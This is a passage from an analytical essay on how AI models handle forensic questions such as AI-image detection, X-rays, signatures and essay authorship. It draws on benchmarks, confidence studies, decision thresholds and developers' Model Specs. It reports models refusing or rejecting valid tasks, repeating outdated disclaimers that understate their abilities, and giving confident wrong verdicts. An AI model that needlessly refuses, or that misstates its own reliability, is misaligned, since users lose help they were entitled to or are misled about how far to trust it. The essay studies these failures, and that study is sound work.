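| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.1 percent | 85.4 percent | 0 percent | 11.5 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without thinking | 25.3 percent | 96.3 percent | 0 percent | 35.0 percent |
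| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.4 percent | 61.5 percent | 17.0 percent | 79.5 percent |

GPT-5 could evidently find most of the flaws but usually didn't check for them. Telling it to check is only a partial solution, because most real requests are probably valid. If 50 of 1,000 requests were flawed, GPT-5 would catch about 42 of them when told to check, but it would also reject about 90 valid requests, so about two thirds of its rejections would be needless.

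Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse when told to check. It rejected valid tasks more often than flawed ones, so a rejection was slight evidence that the task was valid. It also gave the right reason for only 7 percent of the flawed tasks, compared with 77 percent for GPT-5. A milder instruction, to verify only if needed, cut Gemini's rejections of valid tasks to 19.5 percent and raised the share of flaws it detected to 81 percent. The same change lowered the share GPT-4o detected from 81 to 61 percent, so one wording will not suit every model.

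These rates may be somewhat too high. GPT-4o scored the answers, and in a sample of 286 it counted 136 as rejecting or correcting the task, while human reviewers counted 101. Zhou and colleagues did not test the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models, which may be better at noticing flaws unprompted.

On the benchmark, models had particular trouble with covered evidence, ambiguous references and missing information. A request to compare two signatures could fail in the same way, because both pictures may be clear but too few for the comparison. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a model is weak at a task, so a model that notices every blurred receipt could still misread a sharp X-ray.

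### Testing whether the image made a difference

A developer can ask the same question with and without the image and compare the answers. If the answer stays the same, the image may have had little influence, or the model may answer "no fracture" by default and have reached the same answer by correctly reading a healthy wrist. Answers also vary by chance, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the model used the image. When Xun and colleagues removed the images, Hulu-Med 4B, a medical model, switched between right and wrong on 16.3 percent of the questions, although the images raised its score by only 0.3 points.

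Some questions had pictures as their answer options, so a model could not work out the answer from the text. Eight models built for medicine averaged 19.8 percent on these questions, about what guessing would give. Leading general models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 58.6 percent. A user who chose a model because it was built for medicine could easily have picked one that made almost no use of medical images.

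Developers with access to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) can also train a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something about the answer from those numbers. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, to detect when an answer about an image did not depend on the image. They labelled an answer as a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words when they removed the image, and as grounded if the model then said that it was uncertain or could not answer.

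A simple probe on the models' main internal signal classified 57 to 75 percent of answers correctly, depending on the model and the benchmark, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A classifier that read only the text of the answers got 45 to 67 percent, so the probe's advantage was sometimes small. Another probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, got 71 to 97 percent and did best on radiology questions. However, it requires running the model twice, and some of its success may come from the labels, which depend on the same comparison.

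Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that the label "mirage" covers two processes. A model might answer from the wording alone, or it might build something like a false image internally and answer from that. They present this as a hypothesis, and their evidence is a correlation. Whichever process is involved, the probe is meant to detect answers that ignored the image, so it would miss a model that used the X-ray but misread it.

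### Confidence and repeated questions

The simplest signal of competence is the model's stated confidence, which can be useful. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 to identify who wrote anonymous texts and found that when it reported a confidence of 25 percent or more, it was right 87 percent of the time. Its stated confidence understated its accuracy but still helped separate good answers from bad ones. On the portraits, by contrast, most of the models tested in June were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Someone therefore has to test for each task whether stated confidence helps predict accuracy.

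Developers can also ask a question several times, or reword it, and see whether the answers agree. The idea is that a guessing model will give different answers. This catches random errors and answers that depend on the wording, but not mistakes the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such a mistake a self-consistent error, defined as a wrong answer that the model repeats, in substance, in all of 15 random samples.

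*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports how well one common detector catches self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer. The detector scores how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, and a wrong answer should score higher than a right one. It did so 88 percent of the time when the wrong answers varied, but 46 percent of the time for self-consistent errors, slightly worse than chance. The paper also cites a study in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48 percent of the hard science questions where more than 80 percent of its answers agreed, although the researcher had not recorded the exact model versions.

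Althoubi then tested whether reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, makes errors more consistent. The experiment used two Qwen3 models that can run with reasoning on or off without any other change. Each model answered every question in five maths, science and general knowledge tests eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off. For both models on all five tests, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. The larger model's chance of a match on one set of maths problems rose from 30 to 49 percent.

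Reasoning still improved the models overall, cutting the share of questions they got wrong more than half the time from 37 to 14 percent on average. But asking a question repeatedly was less likely to expose the errors that remained. In the smaller model, a higher internal probability for the answer, one measure of confidence, went with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. These were small models answering exam questions, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with photos, scans or the leading assistants.

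Agreement among repeated answers is especially weak evidence for a yes-or-no verdict, because all the wrong answers are the same. Suppose a model calls a certain kind of compressed but genuine photo "fake" 95 percent of the time. Someone who asked about such a photo ten times would get "fake" every time in about 60 percent of cases, and would probably take this as strong confirmation.

Rewording a question can show that a model's answer depends on the phrasing. In the GPT-4.1 study, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 50 to 29 percent when the options were reordered, so some of the earlier correct answers depended on the position of the option rather than its content. But rewording may not reveal a bias towards answering "fake", because the model may lean that way however the user phrases the question.

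### Giving the model its own error rates

A test with known answers can expose consistent errors because it compares the model's verdicts with the truth rather than with each other. A developer could give the assistant a table of the results along with its instructions. For Claude Fable 5, the row on AI-made portraits would show a high false alarm rate, so the assistant could warn a user that an "AI" verdict may well be wrong. If the table had no row for signatures, the assistant could tell the user that nobody had measured its performance on them.

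Nobody seems to have published a test of whether such a table improves an assistant's answers. The table would not reveal a failed upload, and its figures would not apply to a photo much worse than those used to produce them. The assistant would also have to choose the right row, and a heavily edited holiday portrait might not clearly fit any of them.

Even figures from the right row of the table could be misleading. In the Japanese exams, leading commercial models correctly answered 80.2 percent of the questions with endoscopy images, and 79.5 percent of the same questions when the images were removed. There were only 43 of these questions, but a reader who saw only the first figure would credit the models with a skill at reading endoscopy images that the test had hardly measured. For questions about chemical structures, by contrast, the images raised accuracy from 37 to 75 percent.

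A row would also have to record the model's settings, such as its reasoning effort. When Claude Fable 5.2 tried to identify Reddit users it rated as only a little familiar, it named 8 percent of them at the lowest effort and 38 percent at the highest, so a single error rate for the model would be wrong for at least one of those settings.

### When a model's description of itself is out of date

Without such a table, an assistant may rely on a general statement from its training, such as "I cannot detect AI text". That statement was nearly true of GPT-4o in 2024. If Claude Fable 5.2 had learned it, it would refuse questions it could answer well.

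A model can easily pick up an outdated statement of this kind. Most of its training text about AI describes earlier models, and Desai and colleagues note that earlier research had dismissed asking a model whether a text was AI-generated as a detection method. A developer might also train a disclaimer into one version and keep it in the next without testing it again. OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT could not detect AI content. That may still be right for short videos, but by July GPT-5.6 Sol's results on portraits had made it out of date as a general statement.

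Asking the model to reason longer about its abilities won't fix this. Like a forensic examiner doing casework, it usually gets no feedback on whether its verdicts were right, so it has no record to consult. It can repeat what it has read about AI models or make a plausible guess. Self-rated familiarity with an author did predict success at naming authors, perhaps because a model can try to recall a person's work on the spot. It cannot recall how often it mistakes human prose for AI prose in the same way.

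Claims of ability can go out of date too. "I can recognise AI-made portraits" would have been fair for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but misleading for Claude Opus 4.8, which did far worse. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing what assistants say about their ability to detect AI content with how well they do it, so it is unclear whether they more often overstate or understate that ability. A developer can check a particular version by asking it about its ability and then testing it on texts and images of known origin.

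## Refuse, give a qualified opinion, or hand the question on

In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, the American broadcaster NPR asked several chatbots about photos and videos that supposedly showed the fighting. According to Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025), ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that one image was not from that war, but wrongly attributed it to other military operations. Claude said it could not authenticate the material either way.

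ChatGPT and Gemini correctly answered whether the picture showed the current war, while Claude gave no answer. But anyone who repeated ChatGPT and Gemini's attribution of the picture would have spread a new mistake. The most useful reply would probably have answered the question about the war and left out the attribution. NPR did not name the model versions, and so few results can't show which chatbot is better. They do show that an assistant has more choices than answering or refusing. It can give a qualified opinion, which means giving a verdict and explaining how strong it is, what it is based on, and what its error rate is, or that no error rate is known. It can also send the user to better evidence, or answer one part of a question and decline the rest.

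### The argument for declining

The argument for giving no verdict runs roughly like this:

1. The assistant's verdicts on this kind of question are unreliable.
2. Users will treat them as an expert's verdicts.
3. When a verdict is wrong, the harm often falls on someone who never asked for it.
4. Therefore the assistant should give no verdict.

Unreliability is easy to show in some cases. During the same war, an AI-generated video of a bombed-out airport drew almost 7 million views on X, and hundreds of users tagged Grok to ask whether it was real. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council, tabulated more than 300 of Grok's replies. Some said the damage was probably real and others said the video was probably not authentic, sometimes within minutes of each other. The contradiction alone shows that these verdicts were worth little. But other models do well on other tasks.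 By July 2026 the two best models could tell AI-made portraits from photographs better than adults of any age. Nobody knows how good current assistants are at analyzing handwriting. Unreliability is therefore a reason for a particular model to decline the particular questions it can't answer reliably.

It is harder to establish whether users treat the assistant as an expert. In June 2025, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, posted a photo of National Guard members sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles. Some people suspected it was AI-generated and submitted it to ChatGPT, which told them it was fake. Accusations against Newsom then spread online, although a team led by Hany Farid, a media forensics professor at Berkeley, authenticated the photo. Farid said people were submitting images that did not fit the story they wanted to tell. Such users want support rather than advice, and will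 probably drop any caveat in the answer. Granta's publisher, by contrast, quoted Claude's near-certain verdict on a prize story and warned that it might be biased. Mike Caulfield, who studies disinformation, told NPR that chatbots' detailed analyses can be useful to experts but won't always help a novice. An assistant usually can't tell whether a user is an expert or a novice, or whether they will keep its caveats.

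A wrong verdict harms other people in the cases of Newsom, the prize-winning author and any student whose teacher pastes in an essay. It does little harm to others when someone asks about their own wrist. But declining can also hurt people whom a correct verdict would protect, and an argument that counts only the victims of wrong verdicts leaves them out. When the White House posted a doctored photo of an arrested activist, correctly identifying it as altered would have helped the activist.

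The conclusion also needs a fourth premise, that users do at least as well without the verdict. This may not hold, since they might instead rely on the comments under a post, a worse chatbot or their own eyes. Adults in their sixties got 66 percent of the portraits right, so a model that got 80 percent right would do better than they did, although no court should accept its verdicts. This objection is weaker when the user doesn't have to act. A teacher who gets no verdict can mark the essay as usual, and has to defend any suspicion as a hunch. If an AI gives that teacher a confident page, they may think they have proof.

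### When chatbots stopped declining

NewsGuard tested the ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news and found that they repeated the claims more often as they became more willing to answer, The Decoder reports. In August 2024 the chatbots declined to answer 31 percent of the time and repeated the false claim 18 percent of the time. A year later they never declined, and repeated false claims 35 percent of the time. NewsGuard did not call for the refusals to return, arguing that the old strategy had "created the illusion of safety but left users in the dark".

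Correct answers also became more common, rising from 51 to 65 percent if every reply that was neither a refusal nor a false claim was a correct debunking. On that assumption, a 31-point fall in refusals was matched by a 14-point rise in correct answers and a 17-point rise in false ones. That change would be worthwhile only if a false answer did less harm than a correct one did good.

However, the figures don't prove that answering more often caused the increase in false claims. Chatbots gained live web search during the same year, and NewsGuard blames the unreliable sites they then drew on. Fewer refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Perplexity refused nothing in August 2024. It debunked every false claim that month, but a year later it repeated false claims 47 percent of the time. In August 2025 all ten chatbots answered everything, but their rates of false claims ranged from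 10 percent for Claude to 57 percent for Inflection's model. The claims tested came from current news, so they probably differed between the two years as well.

A better test would ask one model the same questions twice, once with permission to decline and once without. The questions would also need to be forensic, because a chatbot can often check a news claim by searching, but no search will show whether an unpublished signature is genuine.

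### The argument for a qualified opinion

People who prefer a qualified opinion argue that weak evidence still has value, that adults can weigh it, and that a refusal withholds information the model could provide.

Evidence has practical value if it could change what the user does. Evidence that raises the chance that a photo is fake from 10 to 50 percent justifies five minutes with a reverse image search, but not an accusation. Evidence that raises it only to 14 percent would change few decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fracture verdicts in December 2025 carried almost no information, so careful wording could not have made them useful. If nobody has measured how strong the evidence is, the assistant can only say that the strength of its opinion is unknown, which gives the user little to weigh.

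The appeal to adults' judgment has some support in the October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The warning is about what people want, but much the same reasoning applies to a user who asks what the model makes of an X-ray of their own wrist and accepts that the answer may be wrong. It does not extend to a teacher asking about a student's essay, because the student has not accepted that risk.

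Weighing evidence is also hard, even for willing adults, because they need a base rate and have to avoid the prosecutor's fallacy. An assistant can do the arithmetic, but it may first have to ask where the photo came from or why the user suspects the essay.

A refusal withholds information only if the model could have answered reliably. A model that can't compare signatures, for example, withholds nothing by declining to compare them. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) counts deliberately withholding information "that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth" as lying by omission. A model that recognises AI-made portraits well but replies that nobody could tell comes close to this. If the model is repeating an outdated disclaimer from its training, the omission isn't deliberate, but the user misses the same information.

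The biggest practical problem with a qualified opinion is that people drop the qualifications when they pass it on, as could easily have happened with Claude's reply to Granta. A qualified opinion is therefore safer when the reader is also the person who will act on it.

### The argument for handing the question on

Sometimes another source can answer better than the assistant. In an example from OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, a user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin". An MD5 hash is a string of characters that a program calculates from a text, and a model that has not memorised it will almost certainly guess wrong. OpenAI approves of a reply that admits uncertainty and names a tool for calculating the hash. A wrong guess counts as a violation even when it begins with "I believe". A hedged guess has almost no value when the user can get the exact answer from a free tool in a second.

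Few forensic questions have a tool like that. A watermark check is quick, but only a positive result is strong evidence. Drafts and file histories can clear a writer, but the Caine Prize needed an investigator and about a month. For a family with two old letters, a document examiner may cost more than the answer is worth, and someone with a sore arm may live hours from a hospital.

Waiting sometimes does little harm. A user who can't tell whether a war video is real can choose not to share it. A newsroom has more to lose, because a competitor may publish a true story first, but it can still wait for a fact-checker. A person with a broken arm who is told to wait for an examiner may wait in pain and heal badly.

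The source an assistant refers users to can be less reliable than the assistant itself. Some of the AI-image detectors that NewsGuard audited frequently flagged real photos as AI-generated, so sending users to one of them may lead to more false accusations. Human examiners also make mistakes. Before referring a user to a detector or an expert, an assistant should consider how often that source is wrong on this kind of material, just as it should before giving its own verdict.

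A referral the user can't act on is in effect a refusal. But an assistant can often give a limited opinion and a referral together. For a suspicious photo, it might describe what it sees, decline to call the photo fake, and suggest the check most likely to settle the question.

### A threshold for answering

Much of the disagreement between these arguments is about costs, so it helps to put numbers on them. Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong answer cost c, and no answer score 0. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected value of answering is:

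p − c(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means:

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, c is 3 and the threshold is 3/4, or 75 percent. At that level, 100 answers would include 75 right ones, which do 75 units of good, and 25 wrong ones, which do 75 units of harm. If c is 99, the threshold is 99 percent, because one mistake cancels the benefit of 99 correct answers.

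The formula works only if p is the real chance of being right. On the portraits, Llama 4 Maverick averaged 87.5 percent confidence, which would clear a 75 percent threshold, but it was right only 58.3 percent of the time. With c at 3, its answers would have lost about 0.67 each on average.

Scoring abstention as 0 also assumes that nothing important happens after the assistant declines. If the user then turns to another source, abstaining has a value of its own, s, and the condition becomes:

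p > (c + s) / (1 + c)

When c is again 3, the threshold falls from 75 to 50 percent if users who get no answer turn to something harmful (s = −1). It rises to 87.5 percent if a good examiner is available (s = +0.5). The objection that users will rely on something worse and the case for handing the question on are therefore both claims about s. An assistant that knows nothing about the user's alternatives can't set its threshold properly.

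The assistant can also give a qualified opinion. Suppose the hedge reduces the value of a right answer to 0.7 and the harm of a wrong one from 3 to 0.7. A qualified opinion is then better than silence whenever p is above 50 percent, and a plain verdict is better than a qualified opinion only when p is above about 88 percent. These numbers assume that users take the hedge into account. If they ignore it, a wrong qualified opinion does the same harm as any other wrong answer, and hedging no longer justifies answering when p is below 75 percent.

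### Why the two mistakes need separate costs

A single threshold has a serious flaw when one answer is much more common than the other. If 5 percent of photos are fake, an assistant that always answers "real" is right 95 percent of the time, so it clears the 75 percent threshold without examining a single photo.

The harm also depends on which way the assistant is wrong. Let q be the chance that the true answer is "yes", meaning that the photo is fake, the essay is AI-written or the lump is serious. A wrong "yes" costs c₁ and a wrong "no" costs c₂. The same reasoning as before gives two thresholds:

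answer "yes" if q > c₁ / (1 + c₁)

answer "no" if q < 1 / (1 + c₂)

Between them, the assistant gives no verdict. The costs in this table are illustrative, and reasonable people would choose different ones:

| Situation | Cost of a wrong "yes" | Cost of a wrong "no" | Answer "yes" if q is above | Answer "no" if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle curiosity about whether a photo is fake | 1 | 1 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
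| A news post with a photo that may be fake | 3 | 3 | 75 percent | 25 percent |
| A student's essay that may be AI-written | 99 | 3 | 99 percent | 25 percent |
| A lump that someone may ignore | 3 | 99 | 75 percent | 1 percent |

When someone asks only out of curiosity, as with a funny animal picture, the assistant can nearly always offer its best guess. Refusing would protect nobody, and one of the two possible answers has at least an even chance of being right.

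For the news post, the same model may have to answer one user and decline to answer another, depending on how many of the portraits each user checks are AI-made. If 5 percent are, GPT-5.6 Sol is right about 75 percent of the time when it calls a portrait AI-made, which is right at the threshold. The figure would be well below the threshold if the model's false alarm rate were as high as its small test allows. If a quarter are AI-made, as may be the case for portraits that already look doubtful to a fact-checker, about 95 percent of its "AI" verdicts are right and it can give one. A newsroom that planned to name and accuse the photographer should treat a false alarm as more harmful and set a higher threshold.

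The student's case is much more demanding. Suppose that 5 percent of essays are AI-written and that the assistant detects 97 percent of them, as Gemini 4 Carbon did with fully AI-written texts. For 99 percent of its "AI" verdicts to be right, it can wrongly flag at most about one in 1,900 human essays. Carbon met that standard on trusted human documents but not on newer news articles, whose authorship is less certain. To confirm that the assistant meets it on its own students' essays, a school would have to test about 5,800 essays known to be human with no false alarms.

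A penalty of 99 for both wrong accusations and wrong clearances would not be a safe compromise, because the assistant could then clear a student only when the chance of AI use was below 1 percent. If a short essay gave no useful evidence, the chance would stay at 5 percent, and the assistant would have to stay silent about a student who was very probably innocent. A penalty of 3 for both errors would let it accuse students when the chance of AI use was 75 percent, so up to one in four of them might be innocent.

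Because the thresholds differ, an assistant that follows the table tells the teacher when an essay is probably human-written and otherwise usually gives no verdict. Teachers who notice this pattern will treat the lack of a verdict as a sign of guilt, with some reason, because the essays without one are on average more likely to be AI-written. The assistant could avoid this by declining every question about who wrote a student's work, but then it could not help the students it would have cleared. It could instead explain that its evidence is too weak to support an accusation, but some teachers will still take that explanation as an accusation.

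Suppose the lump has a 3 percent chance of having a serious cause. "It's harmless" would be right 97 percent of the time, which passes the single 75 percent threshold. But its 3 percent chance of error exceeds the 1 percent limit in the table, which is low because a wrong answer could lose the person the chance of early treatment. "It's serious" would nearly always be wrong. The assistant therefore shouldn't give either verdict, but it should still advise a doctor's appointment, because a user who was hoping to ignore the lump may take silence as permission. That advice doesn't require a verdict that the lump is serious. If missing an illness is 99 times as bad as a needless appointment, an appointment is worthwhile whenever the chance of a serious cause is above 1 percent.

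### What the developers' guidance leaves open

The October 2025 Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI attaches no numbers to this ranking, so it is consistent with any penalty above zero for a wrong answer. An assistant that answers when it has a 10 percent chance of being right and one that waits for 99 percent could both be following it. The ranking also doesn't distinguish a wrong verdict of "AI-written" from a wrong verdict of "human".

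The same document gives some help with deciding how heavily to weigh a wrong answer. It calls for more caution and clearer statements of uncertainty when a mistake could do serious harm. In one example, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. Guessing ibuprofen and replying only "I can't answer that" both count as violations. OpenAI prefers that the assistant explain that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medicine. This is good guidance when the user can fix the problem, but it helps less when the X-ray is sharp and the model reads it badly.

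OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. In the student's case, respect for the teacher's agency is a reason to share the model's opinion, but care for the student is a reason to withhold it unless it is very reliable. Mowshowitz found the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

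OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, and setting the right threshold for a forensic question is probably one of them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. A company that sells a homework checker could therefore set a strict threshold for accusations, but a teacher who wants a blunt yes or no might be able to talk the model out of a cautious default. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so a user can't assume an assistant will follow it in any given case.

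Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the values and behaviour that the company intends Claude to have. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. A model with good judgment might well treat a lump more cautiously than a holiday photo without a rule for each. But a teacher or a patient can't learn from a description of character how sure Claude has to be before it gives a verdict, and would have to find that out from tests.

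## Wording the reply

An assistant that has decided not to call the flooded airport real or fake still has to write something, and its wording affects what the user does next. A useful reply has five parts, in this order:

1. an answer to the question "can you tell?"
2. the particular reason why not
3. what the assistant can observe, and how much that is worth as evidence
4. the check that would settle the matter
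5. what to do in the meantime

An assistant should begin by saying that it can't tell reliably, because details persuade readers. If it starts by describing warped lettering and odd reflections, it has nearly given a verdict before it admits its limits. Readers also quote selectively, and Claude's reply to Granta put a near-certain verdict before its narrower doubts. However, none of the experiments described below compared the same caveat at the start and end of a reply, so this recommendation is based more on reasoning than on measurement.

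The reason has to be specific because each one calls for a different next step:

| Problem | A sentence that names it | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing arrived | "No picture came through with your message." | Send it again |
| The item is too poor | "One genuine signature doesn't show how much this person's signature varies." | Find more samples |
| The model is weak at the task | "In tests, I reported fractures in healthy arms as often as in broken ones." | Ask someone else, since a sharper copy won't help |
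| Nobody has tested the model | "I know of no test of how well I compare signatures." | Treat any opinion as having unknown strength |

The statement "I'm only an AI" applies to every row, so it doesn't help the user choose between these steps. It is also true of a model that judges such items well.

### How people read "I'm not sure"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. Some saw answers half of which opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", while others saw an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems", in half of theirs.

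| What people saw | Gave the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9 percent | 63.9 percent |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 74.8 percent | 72.8 percent |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 77.6 percent | 67.9 percent |
| No AI answers | 58.4 percent | 74.2 percent |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference compared with unhedged answers. Even with them, people did no better than those who had no AI. The unhedged answers did the most damage when they were wrong. People who saw them got 33 percent of those questions right, compared with 65 percent for people without the AI.

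The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong. People in the first-person group were about as accurate on the unhedged answers (73.6 percent) as on the hedged ones (75.7 percent). The hedges therefore seem to have made them warier of the whole system, which helped because it was wrong half the time. The same wariness could do harm with an assistant that is nearly always right. People could also look up the answers, and more reported doing so after a first-person hedge (34 percent) than after an unhedged answer (23 percent), but a family with a disputed will does not have that option.

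*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that models had useful information about their own mistakes but conveyed little of it in their ordinary explanations. In the experiments, 301 people each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities that the models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, had assigned internally. They scored both by how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored 0.75 to 0.78 and the readers 0.59 to 0.60.

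In a second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. Readers were more confident in an answer when the wording was more confident. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers selected the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers judged the answers more accurately. However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. An assistant that admits a limit should therefore also offer a way to check, and it should keep the reply short when it can't give a verdict.

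Newer work suggests that a hedge helps only when it appears on answers that are likely to be wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a puzzle task in which 210 people worked with an AI partner that placed pieces they couldn't see. With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78 percent of wrong placements and couldn't tell them from right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of each piece, and a hedge on the moves they knew were wrong. People then accepted only 36 percent of wrong placements and 74 percent of right ones. When the hedges instead followed the model's own uncertainty, which was barely related to its mistakes, people made no better decisions. An assistant's hedges about photos may also fail to help if they don't appear on the answers that are likely to be wrong.

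More detail about uncertainty can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty on single words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more. One structured display of uncertainty made them click fewer links and search the web less, seemingly because they treated it as a substitute for checking. According to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), whether people check an answer depends mainly on how much they already trust chatbots. A warm conversational style also made people agree more with wrong answers, which is a reason to keep the tone plain.

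### What a disclaimer adds

A disclaimer on every answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it doesn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but it can still make them more careful. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports a trial with 400 people in which one group got advice that always ended with a reminder to verify it. On logic questions from a law school entrance test, this group resisted bad advice 56 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent without the reminder, and followed good advice slightly more often. But when people had to estimate how many objects a picture showed, the reminder did not clearly improve their use of the advice. That task is closer to judging a photo or an X-ray, because the user has no argument to check. The researchers also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every time.

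Medical disclaimers in AI answers have become much rarer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions, 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images, each three times. They counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so advice to see a doctor did not count. On the written questions, the share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent for the only 2022 model to 0.97 percent for the 2025 models.

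The study reports that disclaimers on medical images fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025, but the second figure doesn't fit its own results. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them only on skin images, at a rate of 3.1 percent. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them on 26.9 percent of mammograms, 68.8 percent of chest X-rays and 26.0 percent of skin images. The average over the four models is about 10 percent. Disclaimers did decline in OpenAI's models, with successive versions of GPT-4o going from 11.7 percent of mammograms in May 2024 to none that November, but the decline across the industry was less complete than the 1.05 percent figure suggests.

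Models also attached the older disclaimers more often to images that showed disease. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, gave one on 34 percent of all mammograms but on 52 percent of the most suspicious ones. A patient who noticed this could have taken a missing disclaimer as mild reassurance, though none was intended. Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer adapted to the image and the possible harm, which a fixed sentence can't do.

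Later counts cover text only. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 replies about mental health from 41 models. About 85 percent of the replies recommended seeing a professional, while 11 percent contained a disclaimer. Twenty-one models gave disclaimers in fewer than 2 percent of their replies, and one did so in 91 percent. At least on this subject, models evidently still recommend seeing a professional but have mostly stopped stating their own limits.

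How often a model says "I can't" also depends on how people reach it. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) counted sentences with "I can't" or "I cannot" in answers to 50 health questions. These were uncommon in GPT-5.3 and more common in GPT-5.4, especially when the researchers used the developer interface instead of ChatGPT. Tests through that interface may therefore make an assistant look more cautious than the one people use.

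### Three replies without a verdict

A user sends a screenshot of the flooded airport and asks whether it is real. This reply has a familiar form:

> This image appears to be AI-generated. The lettering on the sign is warped, the reflections are inconsistent and the lighting is unnaturally smooth. AI analysis isn't always accurate, so it's best to check with trusted sources.

The verdict comes first, the details have no stated weight, and the last sentence doesn't tell the user which source to try. A better reply is not much longer:

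> I can't tell whether this photo is real. You've sent a small, compressed screenshot, and compression can hide signs of editing or create false ones. The lettering on one sign is warped, but that also happens in real photos, so it's weak evidence. A reverse image search may find an earlier copy, and the airport or local news should have reported a flood this size. Until you find one of those, I wouldn't share it as news.

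The user can compare the description with the picture and would notice if the assistant described a different one. The reply names the searches because a vague appeal to "trusted sources" leaves the user with all the work. Assistants make such appeals much more often than they show a source. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 answers from real conversations and found wording that invoked research, experts or reports in 31.9 percent and a web address in only 1.3 percent. Their detector overcounts such wording, but after correction, appeals to authority still outnumbered addresses by about 16 to 1.

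Another user has a signature from a will and one from a bank card, and suspects a forgery. A poor reply might sound like an examiner's report:

> The differences in the capital R and the slope of the baseline provide strong support for the view that a different person signed the will. I'm only an AI, and this is not legal advice.

The disclaimer covers the law, but the reply's weak point is the comparison. A more honest version would be:

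> I can't tell whether the same person signed both. I don't know of any test of how well I compare signatures, and one genuine signature doesn't show how much hers varied. The R on the will has a closed loop and the R on the card has an open one, but one person can write both. A forensic document examiner could compare the original will with several of her signatures from about the same time. I'd keep the original safe, ask a lawyer how long you have to object, and not accuse anyone based on this comparison.

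In the third case, someone photographs a chest X-ray on a clinic's screen and asks whether it looks all right:

> I'm not a doctor and can't give medical advice. That said, your lungs look clear and I see no sign of pneumonia or a mass.

This reply puts a limit first and then ignores it. A user who hoped for good news will remember the second sentence. The alternative has to leave something out:

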